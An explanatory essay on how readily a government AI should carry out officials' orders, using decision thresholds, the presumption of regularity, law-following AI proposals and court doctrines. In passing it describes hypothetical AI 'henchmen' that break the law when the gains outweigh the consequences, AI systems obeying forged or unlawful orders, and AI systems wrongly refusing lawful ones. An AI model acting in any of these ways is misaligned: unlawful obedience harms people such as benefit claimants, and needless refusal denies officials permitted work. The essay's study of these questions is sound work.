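# Scaling an AI System's Deference to Official Orders by Stakes and Irreversibility

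## Orders, presumptions and the two ways to be wrong

A government AI acts for a public body and can carry out officials' orders itself, whereas an advisory system only makes recommendations. Officials sometimes order things that the law forbids, so the system's builders must decide how readily it should trust an order. It could obey every order from an authorised account, or it could demand a legal justification for each one, but then the office would get very little done.

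The scaled design is a compromise. The system presumes that a routine order is lawful and carries it out unless it has clear evidence that the order is unlawful. It requires more evidence of lawfulness before acting on an order that affects basic rights, reaches many people at once or is irreversible. An order is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or can do so only with great effort or expense or after lasting harm.

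The design draws on two ideas. Legal scholars recently proposed that AI systems should refuse unlawful orders, while American courts have long tended to give officials the benefit of the doubt. The design needs a scale of deference because these ideas conflict.

### When the subordinate is software

A caseworker whose superior tells her to cut off a claimant's benefits can read the file, ask a colleague, stall or refuse. Fear of legal consequences gives her a reason to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) explains that American officials who violate someone's rights risk prosecution under federal civil-rights statutes, and that state officials also risk a suit for damages. Immunity rules weaken the threat of a lawsuit, and the employer often pays the damages, but the threat of prosecution still matters a good deal. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, quoted in the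 paper, calls that threat "a very powerful check on executive branch officials" when subordinates face it.

None of this works on an AI system, because no prosecutor can jail one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, an essay about government, that training for loyalty could leave a system more averse to disobeying its superior than to anything a court might do.

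A prison example in the longer article shows how much depends on having a person to sue. A prisoner needs a dose of medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden, wanting to make an example of him, forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, which is too late. He can at least sue the warden, and the state will probably pay, even though it has immunity itself. If an AI agent held the warden's job and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it, because it is not a "person" under the statute that allows the suit. With no liable warden, the state has no debt to cover. A claim against the medical staff would also fail, because they were deceived. The example assumes a state with very strong immunity, such as Alabama.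 A legislature could presumably pass a new statute to compensate the prisoner, but that would not make the agent afraid of being sued.

Speed and numbers matter as well, though here the case rests more on reasoning than on evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to supply mental labour at low cost and on a massive scale. Suppose an agency wants to stop tens of thousands of payments. With human staff the job takes weeks and passes through many hands, and any of those people can object, call a lawyer or talk to a newspaper while most of the money is still going out. A government AI could finish overnight. Because its copies run the same model, they will probably all read the order the same way, so the one awkward clerk in twenty never turns up. (The same uniformity would turn a single mistaken refusal into a refusal everywhere.)

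This point also applies to politics. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and bureaucrats to cooperate, and some may not. O'Keefe and colleagues consider that reluctance a significant safeguard against tyranny, one that loyal AI systems in the same jobs would seriously weaken.

Other scholars seem to share this worry. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could keep private companies' AI agents in line, but few contested the premise that liability will deter government AI less than it deters human officials. People who attend a workshop on law-following AI are not a random sample, but their near-agreement carries some weight because they were willing to disagree about a closely related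 question.

### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe and his co-authors respond by proposing law-following AI, which is designed to refuse both unlawful orders and unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones. The second kind of refusal would apply if, for example, an investigator asked for evidence of tax fraud and the quickest way to get it was to break into a suspect's phone.

They contrast this with what they call "AI henchmen", systems that are loyal to a superior and consider the law only for the consequences of breaking it. A henchman may obey the law out of caution, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would endanger the cargo, but it breaks the law when the benefits outweigh the consequences.

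The proposal would make AI agents "legal actors", entities that have legal duties but not necessarily rights. The duties would come from a core of important law, chiefly constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that agents obey every law perfectly.

The proposal begins with government partly because AI agents lack the fear of punishment that helps restrain human officials, and partly because remedies after the fact are weak there even against humans. Officials may have immunity, employers who cover their damages, or the prospect of a pardon. American law therefore already tries to prevent unlawful official action through injunctions, oaths, supervision and rules that bar certain lawbreakers from sensitive jobs. The proposal adds a design requirement for AI agents. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress attach it to funding, so that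 an agency would have to demonstrate that its AI agents follow the law before deploying them. They care most about coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration, and the requirement may be unnecessary for an agent that designs leaflets for national parks.

A stricter policy would keep AI agents out of government altogether. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of this, though they take no firm position on when it would be right. A ban would forgo real gains in public services. It could also leave officials unable to supervise private AI systems too capable for unaided humans to check, and foreign competitors might use AI agents anyway. They seem more troubled by the opposite objection, that proving a system follows the law might slow adoption so much that it harms the state's ability to function. They are optimistic about solving this but admit that the work remains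 to be done.

Often nobody can be sure whether an order is lawful, and the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues doesn't tell a designer how an AI should handle such cases. They are open to letting a law-following AI sometimes take an action that it judges may be illegal. They list how much legal risk to allow, and how the system should reason under uncertainty, among their open research questions. The scaled design is one possible answer to the question of how much risk to allow.

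### The presumption of regularity

Courts have long faced the same uncertainty. They start from the presumption of regularity, under which they assume that officials acted lawfully and in good faith unless evidence shows otherwise. A well-known statement of it comes from a dispute over German patents.

Under a statute passed during the First World War, the United States seized chemical patents that belonged to enemy nationals. In 1919 Francis Garvan, the official in charge of seized property, began selling them privately and without advertisement to the Chemical Foundation, a company set up at the government's instigation to license them to American firms. The Foundation, of which Garvan was also president, paid $271,850 in all. The United States later sued to undo the sale, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents cheaply and had deceived President Wilson and others,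 but it lost in all three courts that heard the case.

In *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926), the US Supreme Court wrote that courts presume that public officers "have properly discharged their official duties" unless there is "clear evidence to the contrary". Frank Polk, a State Department official acting for the President, had signed the orders that authorised the private sale. The government now claimed that he had not known the material facts, but the Court presumed that he had. It presumed the same of the President, who had later ratified the sale, and declined to review the reasons stated in Polk's orders or the facts behind them.

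The Court's presumption covered what the officials knew and why they acted, but not whether the law authorized them to act. The justices read the wartime statute themselves to decide whether it allowed a private sale at all. They did the same with a criminal law against conflicts of interest, and concluded that it did not apply. A government AI that borrowed the doctrine in this form could assume that a manager who stops a payment has looked at the file, but not that some statute lets the manager stop it without notice.

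Later descriptions mostly fit this picture. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Government Gets it Right* (2025), the presumption shields an agency from judicial inquiry into the validity of its process, the completeness of its record and the internal motives of its staff. In a lawsuit between private parties, by contrast, establishing such basic facts might take extensive fact-finding. Rozenshtein (2025), in *What Happens When Courts Can't Trust the Executive Branch?*, puts the burden of rebuttal squarely on the challenger, who needs substantial evidence of irregularity, bad faith or pretext. (His essay is mainly about how far lower courts had stopped trusting the government's word by April 2025.)

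The limits of the presumption of regularity are less clear. *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (Gavoor and Platt, 2022) argues that lawyers wrongly conflate it with a separate presumption of good faith, and calls for the Supreme Court or Congress to set a proper standard. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the presumption as an array of principles rather than a single rule of proof, and notes that it can count against the government when an agency departs from its own established procedures. Another Lawfare contributor, who filed a Supreme Court brief for former high-ranking officials, denies that the presumption changes the standard of pleading or proof at all. Telling an AI system to "apply the presumption of regularity" therefore doesn't specify how much evidence should overcome an order.

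Still, officials could hardly work without some such presumption. Rozenshtein argues that if judges examined the motives behind every government action, they would overwhelm themselves, paralyse the executive and discourage lawful work. The same holds inside an office. As the Supreme Court remarked in the patent case, the President cannot exercise all his functions in person, so he acts through others, who in turn act through others. A clerk at the end of that chain who wanted proof of every link could not keep up with routine work. Having lawyers on call would not solve the problem for an AI system either. O'Keefe and colleagues, in the workshop proceedings, accept that it should sometimes consult human lawyers, but warn that doing so at every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency.

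Applying the doctrine to a government AI creates a problem that courts usually avoid. A court usually reviews something officials have already done, with a challenger there to find contrary evidence. A government AI acts before any such review, usually with nobody to argue the other side, and the person whose benefit is about to stop may not know that the order exists. Unless the system looks for contrary evidence itself, a presumption that was rebuttable in court becomes close to unconditional obedience in practice.

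### Two mistakes

A system that acts under uncertainty will sometimes make one of two mistakes. One is wrongful compliance, which means carrying out an order that is in fact unlawful. In a variant of the prison example, the warden is human and a government AI runs the pharmacy. The forged note looks like any other instruction from the physician, so the system withholds the medicine.

Wrongful refusal means declining an order that is in fact lawful. The workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues give the military example of an autonomous weapon that refuses to engage a lawful target while allied soldiers are relying on it.

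Both definitions depend on what the law permits, not on what the system concluded at the time. A careful system can therefore make either mistake, and some mistakes will be discovered only if a court rules. Given the same evidence, a system that refuses more readily will wrongly comply less often and wrongly refuse more often. A check, meaning a pause to seek more evidence or a second approval, can reduce both mistakes, but some orders leave no time for one. How readily the system should refuse depends on how harmful each mistake would be.

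Wrongly refusing an order is also easier to notice than wrongly obeying one. When the system refuses a lawful order, the official will complain within minutes, but someone who loses a benefit because it obeyed an unlawful order may take months to find out what happened. A supplier that tuned its system by counting complaints would probably make it more compliant without deciding to.

### Five orders

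Five invented orders illustrate the problem. Each reaches a government AI through the proper channel, from an official who normally gives orders of that kind.

- **Order A:** reschedule 200 food-safety inspections.
- **Order B:** stop one person's benefit, while an appeal is still open to that person.
- **Order C:** permanently delete an agency's case records.
- **Order D:** stop the benefits of 50,000 people tonight.
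- **Order E:** within ten minutes, cut off a network that is attacking hospitals.

An AI system cannot tell from the wording alone whether any of these orders is lawful. Order C could be the routine disposal of files that the agency no longer has to keep, or an attempt to destroy evidence before an investigation. The inspections in order A could be moving because three inspectors are ill, or because a restaurant owner has a friend in the department. Order D resembles order B repeated 50,000 times, but a mistake in D could leave thousands of households short of rent before any appeal body opens in the morning, whereas individual claimants can appeal mistakes in B. If order E is lawful, spending ten minutes looking for proof prolongs the attack on the hospitals by ten minutes, but if the official has named the wrong network, obeying disconnects people who did nothing.

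## How the costs of the two mistakes set the evidence required

A designer who wants one rule for all five orders has to consider both how bad each mistake would be and how likely it is. A standard method from decision theory is to multiply the loss an action would cause in each possible case by the probability of that case, add the results for each action, and choose the action with the smallest total.

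### The threshold

Let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, given what the system knows so far. Estimating p is hard, so we assume for now that the system has an estimate. Let Lc be the loss from wrongful compliance and Lr the loss from wrongful refusal. Both should include harm to everyone affected. For the food-safety inspections, Lr includes harm to diners as well as to the department.

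If the system complies, it causes the loss Lc with probability p, so the expected loss is p × Lc. If it refuses, the order was lawful after all with probability 1 − p, and the expected loss is (1 − p) × Lr. Complying is better when p × Lc is smaller than (1 − p) × Lr, which rearranges to:

**comply when p < Lr / (Lr + Lc)**

The fraction on the right is the threshold, the highest probability of unlawfulness at which the system still carries out the order. The threshold is 50% when the losses are equal. It falls to 10% if wrongful compliance is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, and to 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

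### Adding a check

The system can often check whether the order is lawful before deciding. Let K be the loss from checking, including staff time and any harm from the delay, and assume for now that the check settles the question. The system then obeys if the order is lawful and refuses if it is not, so its only loss is K, whatever the value of p.

A check beats immediate compliance when K is less than p × Lc, that is, when p is above K/Lc. It beats immediate refusal when K is less than (1 − p) × Lr, that is, when p is below 1 − K/Lr. Putting the two together:

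**check when K/Lc < p < 1 − K/Lr**

The system should comply at once when p is below this range and refuse at once when p is above it. If K is so large that K/Lc exceeds 1 − K/Lr, the range is empty and the plain threshold applies. Otherwise, the option to check lowers the threshold in practice, because the system complies without further evidence only when p is below K/Lc.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work from sound and speech, sets a very similar lower limit on confidence. The agent should act without asking only if its chance of being wrong is smaller than the cost of asking divided by the full cost of a wrong action, including the lost benefit of the right action. In the paper, the cost of a wrong action grows with irreversibility, so an agent needs more confidence to unlock a door than to play a song.

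### Three orders worked through

The table applies both formulas to three of the five invented orders. The losses are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them.

| Order | Lc | Lr | K | Threshold without a check | Range of p in which a check is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reschedule 200 inspections | 10 | 10 | 6 | 50% | none |
| C: permanently delete case records | 1,000 | 10 | 1 | about 1% | 0.1% to 90% |
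| E: cut off a network attacking hospitals | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

Checking Order A is never worthwhile. Even at p = 50%, where the system is most uncertain, complying and refusing each have an expected cost of 5, while the check costs 6. The system should follow the new schedule unless the order is more likely unlawful than not.

Wrongly complying with order C destroys records that nobody can restore, whereas wrongly refusing it leaves some old files on a server a while longer. At p = 2%, the expected loss is 20 for complying, 9.8 for refusing and 1 for checking. Checking remains the best choice unless p is below 0.1%, when deleting straight away is better, or above 90%, when refusing without checking is better.

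Either mistake on Order E would cause enormous losses, and checking also causes a large loss because the attack continues in the meantime. If the probability that the order is unlawful is p = 30%, the expected loss is 300 for complying, 400 for checking and 700 for refusing, so the system should cut off the network. Anyone who finds this reckless probably thinks that disconnecting an innocent network is worse than letting the attack continue. In that case, the right correction is to raise Lc, which lowers the threshold.

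Orders A and E have the same threshold, although the losses in E are a hundred times larger. The threshold falls when wrongful compliance is much worse than wrongful refusal, so the common explanation of the scaled design, that high stakes call for more evidence, is not quite right. Kaplow (2012) makes this point about criminal trials in *Burden of Proof*, an article on how strong evidence should have to be in court. Lawyers justify the high standard of proof by the high stakes for the defendant, but high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and multiplying both losses by the same factor doesn't change how much evidence is required.

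Large losses on both sides are a reason to put more effort into checking, if there is time, even where they are no reason to lean towards refusal. If a check in order E added a loss of only 6, as it does in order A, it would be worth making for any p between 0.6% and 99.4%.

The same reasoning applies to order D, the overnight stop on 50,000 benefits. If both losses were 50,000 times those of order B, the threshold would stay the same. But one legal opinion can cover the whole batch, so the check costs hardly more than it would for a single claimant and is worthwhile even when p is tiny. The threshold falls only if Lc grows faster than the other loss. It probably does here, since the missed rents add to Lc, while the treasury loses little if the official has to resubmit the order in the morning.

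### How much evidence that takes

A low threshold means that evidence is required, and Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, gives the amount. After a new piece of evidence, the odds that an order is unlawful equal the previous odds multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the order were unlawful, divided by its probability if the order were lawful.

Suppose the system starts at p = 1% for order C and can delete without a further check once p falls to 0.1%. The odds must then fall from 1:99 to 1:999, a factor of about ten, so the system needs evidence that is about ten times as likely if the order is lawful as if it is unlawful. A disposal number issued by the national archive would lower p to about 0.1% if such numbers accompanied 90% of lawful deletion orders and 9% of unlawful ones. If the number is missing, p rises from 1% to about 8%.

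Two independent pieces of evidence would also suffice if each were a little over three times as likely under a lawful order as under an unlawful one. Two documents that one dishonest official could have faked are not independent, so the second adds little to the first. A confirmation from the sender's account is almost no evidence against a stolen password, because a thief would confirm as readily as the real official.

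The same arithmetic helps to explain the presumption of regularity. If 1% of routine orders are unlawful, a system with a threshold of 50% needs evidence about a hundred times likelier under an unlawful order before it refuses one. A designer can get strong deference on routine work just from the fact that most orders are lawful, without assuming that wrongful refusal is especially harmful. (Courts attach their own standards of proof to different kinds of case, and few of them state those standards as percentages.)

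Real checks leave some uncertainty, which narrows the range of p in which they are worth making. Suppose the check on order C gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not the order is lawful. The range then shrinks from 0.1%–90% to roughly 0.2%–7%. At p = 10%, for example, a clean result would lower p only to 1.2%, which is still above the threshold of about 1%. The system would refuse whatever the check found, so there would be no point in running it.

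*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents that verify a stored belief before acting on it. Past a certain stake, no result from an imperfect verifier could make the agent willing to act, so verifying is a waste. A quick check by a busy supervisor may therefore help with orders of moderate stakes but not with the gravest ones, which need a much better check or a refusal.

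Human reviewers make mistakes too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026), which studies robots that can question a person after a failed task, assumes that the person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. Without measurements, nobody should assume that a duty lawyer at midnight is much more reliable.

The cost K also depends on whom the system asks. In *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026), an agent missing a piece of information can search for it or ask a human with limited time. In a worked example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs no more than 1.5 units. At a cost of 8 it asks only after three failed searches, and at 60 only after six. For a government AI, the equivalent would be to look up the agency's disposal schedule before interrupting a lawyer.

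### Irreversibility enters twice

Lc is larger when an order is irreversible because nobody can cut the loss short later. If an official wrongly stops one person's benefit, the harm lasts for some weeks until an appeal restores the payments, but a deleted file stays lost even if an appeal succeeds.

A designer can sometimes change the order instead of demanding more evidence. Suppose the agency keeps a backup for 60 days, which lowers Lc for order C from 1,000 to 20 (again an illustrative figure). The threshold rises from about 1% to 33%, and a check is worthwhile only when p is above 5%. Keeping a backup may well be easier than finding evidence that would take p below one in a thousand.

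Irreversibility also gives waiting a value of its own. The French economist Claude Henry (1974) and Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this idea in separate papers. Arrow and Fisher's paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considers wild land that a developer could build on now or later. Nobody can undo the building, but people may learn over time how much the land is worth unspoilt. A planner should therefore place extra value on leaving the land alone for now, because that keeps both choices open. This holds even if the planner isn't averse to risk.

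Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and waiting might provide more information.

For order C at p = 0.5%, a system that had to choose today between deleting the records and keeping them for good should delete them, since the expected loss is 5, against 9.95 for refusing. If an archivist can say tomorrow whether the deletion is lawful, and a day's delay adds a loss of 1, the system should wait, because it can still delete the records tomorrow but could not use the archivist's answer once they were gone. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning,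 given that the decision-maker has postponed, from the net value of postponing. Here the first is 5 and the second is 4, after subtracting the loss from the delay.

If waiting won't bring new information, it has drawbacks and no benefit. The risk of irreversible harm doesn't always favour delay either. In the case of order E, patients may be permanently harmed while the system waits, so complying and waiting can both do lasting damage.

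The check formula already includes this option value, because checking is a way of waiting in order to learn. Adding a premium for patience to the formula would count the same benefit twice, while comparing only compliance with refusal would omit it and lead the AI to delete too readily. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of his conclusions about this value had to change when the developer could choose how much to build rather than all or nothing. A government AI may have the same freedom, since it could delete the files that are clearly past their date and hold the rest.

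### The same rule in engineering and in court

Engineers met this problem when they built machines to recognise patterns. A machine could guess what an unclear pattern was, or it could decline to guess and pass the pattern on. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for declining, which engineers call the reject option. (The word is confusing in this context, since the machine's "reject" corresponds to a check and not to a refusal.)

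*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with the cost of an error set at 1 and the cost of declining at c. The system declines when the most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c. Orders A and E fit this form because each order's two losses are equal, so c is K divided by the loss. For order E, c is 0.4, and the system should check when neither "lawful" nor "unlawful" has a probability above 60%. For order A, c is 0.6, so the system would check only if both answers had a probability of at most 40%, which is impossible because the two probabilities add up to 100%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) excludes such cases by assuming that c is below one half.

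*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the idea to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The robot may carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The paper sets the loss from executing an unsafe instruction at 20 and from refusing a clear one at 4. The loss from asking is 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1 in 19, refuse when that probability is above 3 in 5, and otherwise ask. The loss from asking is greater for an unsafe instruction because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. An official who wants an unlawful order carried out could press a government AI in the same way, so K may be higher when the order is unlawful.

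In tests with three small language models, Derner's method carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks its average loss per instruction was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included telling the model the losses from each mistake. In settings for which Derner had not tuned the method, its loss was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons, but significantly higher in none. The tests used written instructions, and judging whether an order is lawful is presumably harder than noticing that a household task is dangerous. Still, the results suggest that the arithmetic can improve behaviour when something outside the model does it.

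Judges face the problem when they decide whether to issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops someone from acting until a trial. In Posner (1986), *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a maker of surgical staplers had declared its contract with its distributor at an end, and the distributor wanted the contract enforced in the meantime. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant the injunction if, and only if:

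**P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd**

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp the harm to the plaintiff if the court wrongly denies the injunction, and Hd the harm to the defendant if the court wrongly grants it. Refusing an order is like granting an injunction against it. Replacing P with p, Hp with Lc and Hd with Lr turns the inequality into the threshold formula.

Posner presented the formula as a summary of what courts already did and cited a 1978 article by the legal scholar John Leubsdorf, *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions*, so writers often attach both names to it. The formula counts only irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money would not put right. In the stapler case, the harm to the distributor was irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and might never have paid an award. For a government AI, this suggests that Lc should depend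 on whether people can actually obtain the remedies the law provides.

### Can anyone measure the losses?

Judge Luther Swygert, dissenting in the same case, complained that the majority never gave a number for any of the variables in Posner's formula, and he believed that nobody ever could. He also asked why anyone should bother with the formula if it added nothing to the existing test. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, a law-review article, called Posner's approach "an abomination in theory and practice". Even Posner conceded that judges usually cannot quantify the factors. In the stapler case, estimates of the distributor's unsold stock ran from $10 million to almost $30 million, and the court simply called the threatened loss substantial.

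The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the objection to it is weaker than it looks. Somebody has to say whether wrongly destroying an archive is roughly ten times or a hundred times as bad as wrongly keeping it, but nobody has to put a value on the archive itself. If one official says 50 times and another says 200, their thresholds for order C will be about 2% and 0.5%, but they will still agree about an order with p at 20%. Derner describes the figures in the robot study as a statement of preference rather than an estimate, and that seems the right way to regard these ratios too.

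If the two losses have no common unit, a designer can set a target instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) shows that three ways of posing the problem lead to the same kind of rule. A designer can assign a loss to abstaining, cap the average loss on the cases the system decides, or fix the share of cases it must decide. For example, an agency could require that no more than one in 10,000 of the deletions it carries out be unlawful, and have the system handle as many orders as possible within that limit. The agency would still be making a value judgement, but in a form that a legislature could debate.

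Swygert's question also applies differently to software. A judge can decide by intuition, without assigning numbers. A system that complies at p = 4% and refuses at p = 6% is acting as if wrongful compliance were about 20 times as bad as wrongful refusal, even if no one chose that ratio. Writing the ratio down at least lets people see it and object to it.

People may not easily agree on how much evidence to require. For *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, three computer-science students labelled 156 scenarios, some of which differed only in whether the user could undo the action. Their agreement on whether the agent should simply act was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Officials and claimants would probably disagree more, since they bear different losses.

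Part of the objection still holds. Under the formula, a large enough loss on one side can outweigh any loss on the other, and some people will argue that no amount of administrative convenience could justify knowingly risking, say, the right to vote. A fixed prohibition would fit their view better than a very low threshold.

### Small errors at low thresholds

Whether the system estimates p at 1% or 0.1% rarely matters when the threshold is 50%, but for order C it determines whether the system checks first or deletes immediately. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong.

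Language models make this worse if their estimates are coarse. Derner asked each model the same question ten times and counted the answers, which were often unanimous. A unanimous vote corresponds to one fixed probability, say 93%, however strong the case behind it. If the rule requires 95%, the robot will never act on an instruction. For this reason, two of the six model set-ups carried out no clear instructions when they relied on the vote alone. Adding finer-grained ratings of risk and ambiguity fixed the problem.

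Agencies will also struggle to verify such low figures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand deletion orders are unlawful, an agency would need to examine about 3,000 of them and find none unlawful, which would take 150 years at 20 orders a year.

When a check causes little loss, overestimating p does much less harm than underestimating it. Suppose that the true p for order C is 1% but the system estimates 0.05%. It deletes at once, with an expected loss of 10 where a check would have meant a loss of 1, so the error wastes 9 units. If the true p is 0.05% and the system estimates 1%, it loses 1 by checking when deleting would have meant an expected loss of 0.5, so the error wastes half a unit. A designer who is unsure of the estimates should therefore round p upwards for orders like C. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes setting a separate threshold for each class of case,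 which worked better than Chow's single threshold on remote-sensing images. Neither method helps much with order E, where a needless check causes a loss of 400.

### Officials respond to the rule

Kaplow's main objection is that p should not carry so much weight. He argues that a court's burden of proof matters chiefly for its effect on what people do before they reach court. If courts demand less evidence, more people expect punishment for harmful acts, and some refrain. Some people also give up harmless acts for fear of a mistaken verdict. The best standard balances these two effects, and the probability that a particular defendant is guilty has little bearing on it. The size of each effect depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. If the expected penalty for a harmful act rises from 100 to 110, for instance, the increase deters only those who stood to gain between 100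 and 110.

Officials would also respond to a government AI's thresholds. An official who wants to stop 50,000 benefits unlawfully could send 50,000 separate orders that each look minor, or forge whatever document the system accepts. An honest official might stop proposing useful deletions because the paperwork is tiresome. Another might document lawful orders better, which would be a gain. Kaplow similarly expects that when courts demand more proof, prosecutors may bring fewer cases but put more work into each. He also thinks strong evidence is especially valuable where a government might pursue its political opponents, though those cases are hard to identify in advance and treating every case as one of them has serious drawbacks.

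Kaplow's own article contains a partial reply. He separately analyses permission for future conduct, such as licences, drug approvals and mergers. In these cases the decision-maker should weight the possible harms and benefits by their probabilities, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary licence. An order to a government AI resembles a request for permission because the action has not happened yet, so the threshold formula fits it better than it would fit a criminal trial. But officials will anticipate the AI's answer, which makes this what Kaplow calls a mixed case, where the best threshold reflects both the action at hand and the effect on future behaviour.

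In practice the correction matters most when an agency reviews its own records. Suppose that officials send 1,000 deletion orders a year, ten of them unlawful. The agency introduces checks, officials learn of them, and the unlawful orders almost cease. A reviewer now finds that p is below 0.1% and concludes from the formula that the checks are no longer worthwhile. But without them the ten unlawful deletions would return, at a cost of 10,000 units a year on the illustrative figures, while the checks cost 1,000. Kaplow notes the same illusion in criminal justice, where protections that successfully deter government abuse can make the standard of proof look too high. A rough remedy is to use the value p would have if officials knew their orders would not be checked.

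## How courts and military law vary their demands

Judges have spent decades deciding when a government must justify itself more thoroughly, who has to produce the evidence and how strong it must be, though they seldom write down a probability of unlawfulness or a ratio of losses. The requirements differ among American equal-protection law, the proportionality tests of Canada and Germany, and the standards of proof in American hearings. Soldiers have a separate rule, which they must apply on the spot and can go to prison for misapplying.

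### Tiers of scrutiny and Marshall's sliding scale

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone equal protection of the laws. Nearly every statute treats some people differently from others, for example by licensing only those who pass a test. Courts can't examine all of these differences closely, so they sort laws into three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a law there | Who carries the burden | What they must show |
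|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Anything not listed below, such as ordinary business regulation | The challenger | No conceivable legitimate purpose could rationally support the law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law classifies people by sex, or by birth outside marriage | The government | The law is substantially related to an important objective |
| Strict scrutiny | The law classifies people by race or nationality, or burdens a fundamental right such as voting | The government | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and nothing less restrictive would do |

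The level of scrutiny a court chooses often decides the case. *Equal Protection of the Laws and San Antonio Independent School* (Gammon, 1977) described the system when its middle tier was only just taking shape. A court applied strict scrutiny if it first found a fundamental interest or a suspect classification. Otherwise the state could win on any reason a judge could imagine, even one the legislature had never considered.

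The U.S. Supreme Court's *San Antonio School District v. Rodriguez* (1973) shows how much that first step can affect the outcome. Texas funded its schools partly through local property taxes, so districts with valuable property could spend more on each pupil. Parents from a poor district sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that education was not a fundamental right under the Constitution and that the case involved no suspect class. It therefore applied the lenient test, and Texas won.

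Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, argued that the Court had always adjusted its scrutiny to the constitutional importance of the interest at stake and the invidiousness of the classification, rather than working in tiers. He cited cases in which the Court had announced the lenient test and then applied a tougher one. In *Reed v. Reed* (1971), for example, Idaho preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates, to spare its courts a hearing. The state's supreme court had supplied a conceivable reason, that men usually had more business experience. That should have been enough under a true rational-basis test, but the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down.

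Marshall proposed to do this openly. Courts would give an interest that the Constitution doesn't mention more weight the more closely a constitutional guarantee depended on it. The Constitution does not guarantee a vote in state elections, for instance, but it does protect political rights closely tied to that vote, so a court should look hard at a law that distributes the vote unequally. Ordinary economic interests are only distantly related to any guarantee, and businesses can usually protect themselves in the legislature.

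The majority replied that a variable standard would turn the U.S. Supreme Court into a "super-legislature" that picked the interests it liked. Marshall answered that the justices were already privately choosing which cases deserved special care, and that only open debate about the reasons would fix this.

The Court never adopted Marshall's sliding scale and added the middle tier instead. When he spelled out a standard in later cases, it tended to resemble that tier, so a sliding scale may have fewer distinct settings in practice than on paper. Neither approach measures how many people a law affects or whether the harm can be undone. A law on business licences gets the same lenient review whether it affects ten people or ten million.

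### Proportionality in Canada

Canadian courts use one test for every limit on a right. It comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. Under the Narcotic Control Act, once the prosecution proved possession, the court had to presume that he meant to sell the drug unless he proved otherwise. The judges held that this violated the presumption of innocence. They then considered whether the government could justify the violation, in steps that Canadian courts still follow:

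1. The government's objective must be pressing and substantial.
2. The measure must have a rational connection to that objective.
3. It must impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary.
4. Its benefits must outweigh its harmful effects.

The drug law failed at the second step. Suppressing trafficking was important enough, but possessing a small amount is weak evidence that someone intends to sell it. Any presumption in the state's favour needs some factual link between what the state has proved and what the court is asked to presume. The presumption of regularity has such a link only while most orders of the relevant kind are lawful.

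The person who complains must first show that the state limited a right. The government must then prove its case on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, an official guide to the test. In the published summary of *Oakes*, the standard is instead "a very high degree of probability". Both descriptions have a basis in the judgment, because Chief Justice Brian Dickson started from the civil standard but borrowed the English judge Lord Denning's idea that it contains degrees which vary with the subject. In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), a civil suit over alleged sexual abuse, the Supreme Court of Canada abandoned this approach, which was close to a sliding scale of proof. It held that judges should always scrutinise the evidence with care, but that there is only one civil standard, which does not rise with the seriousness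 of the allegation.

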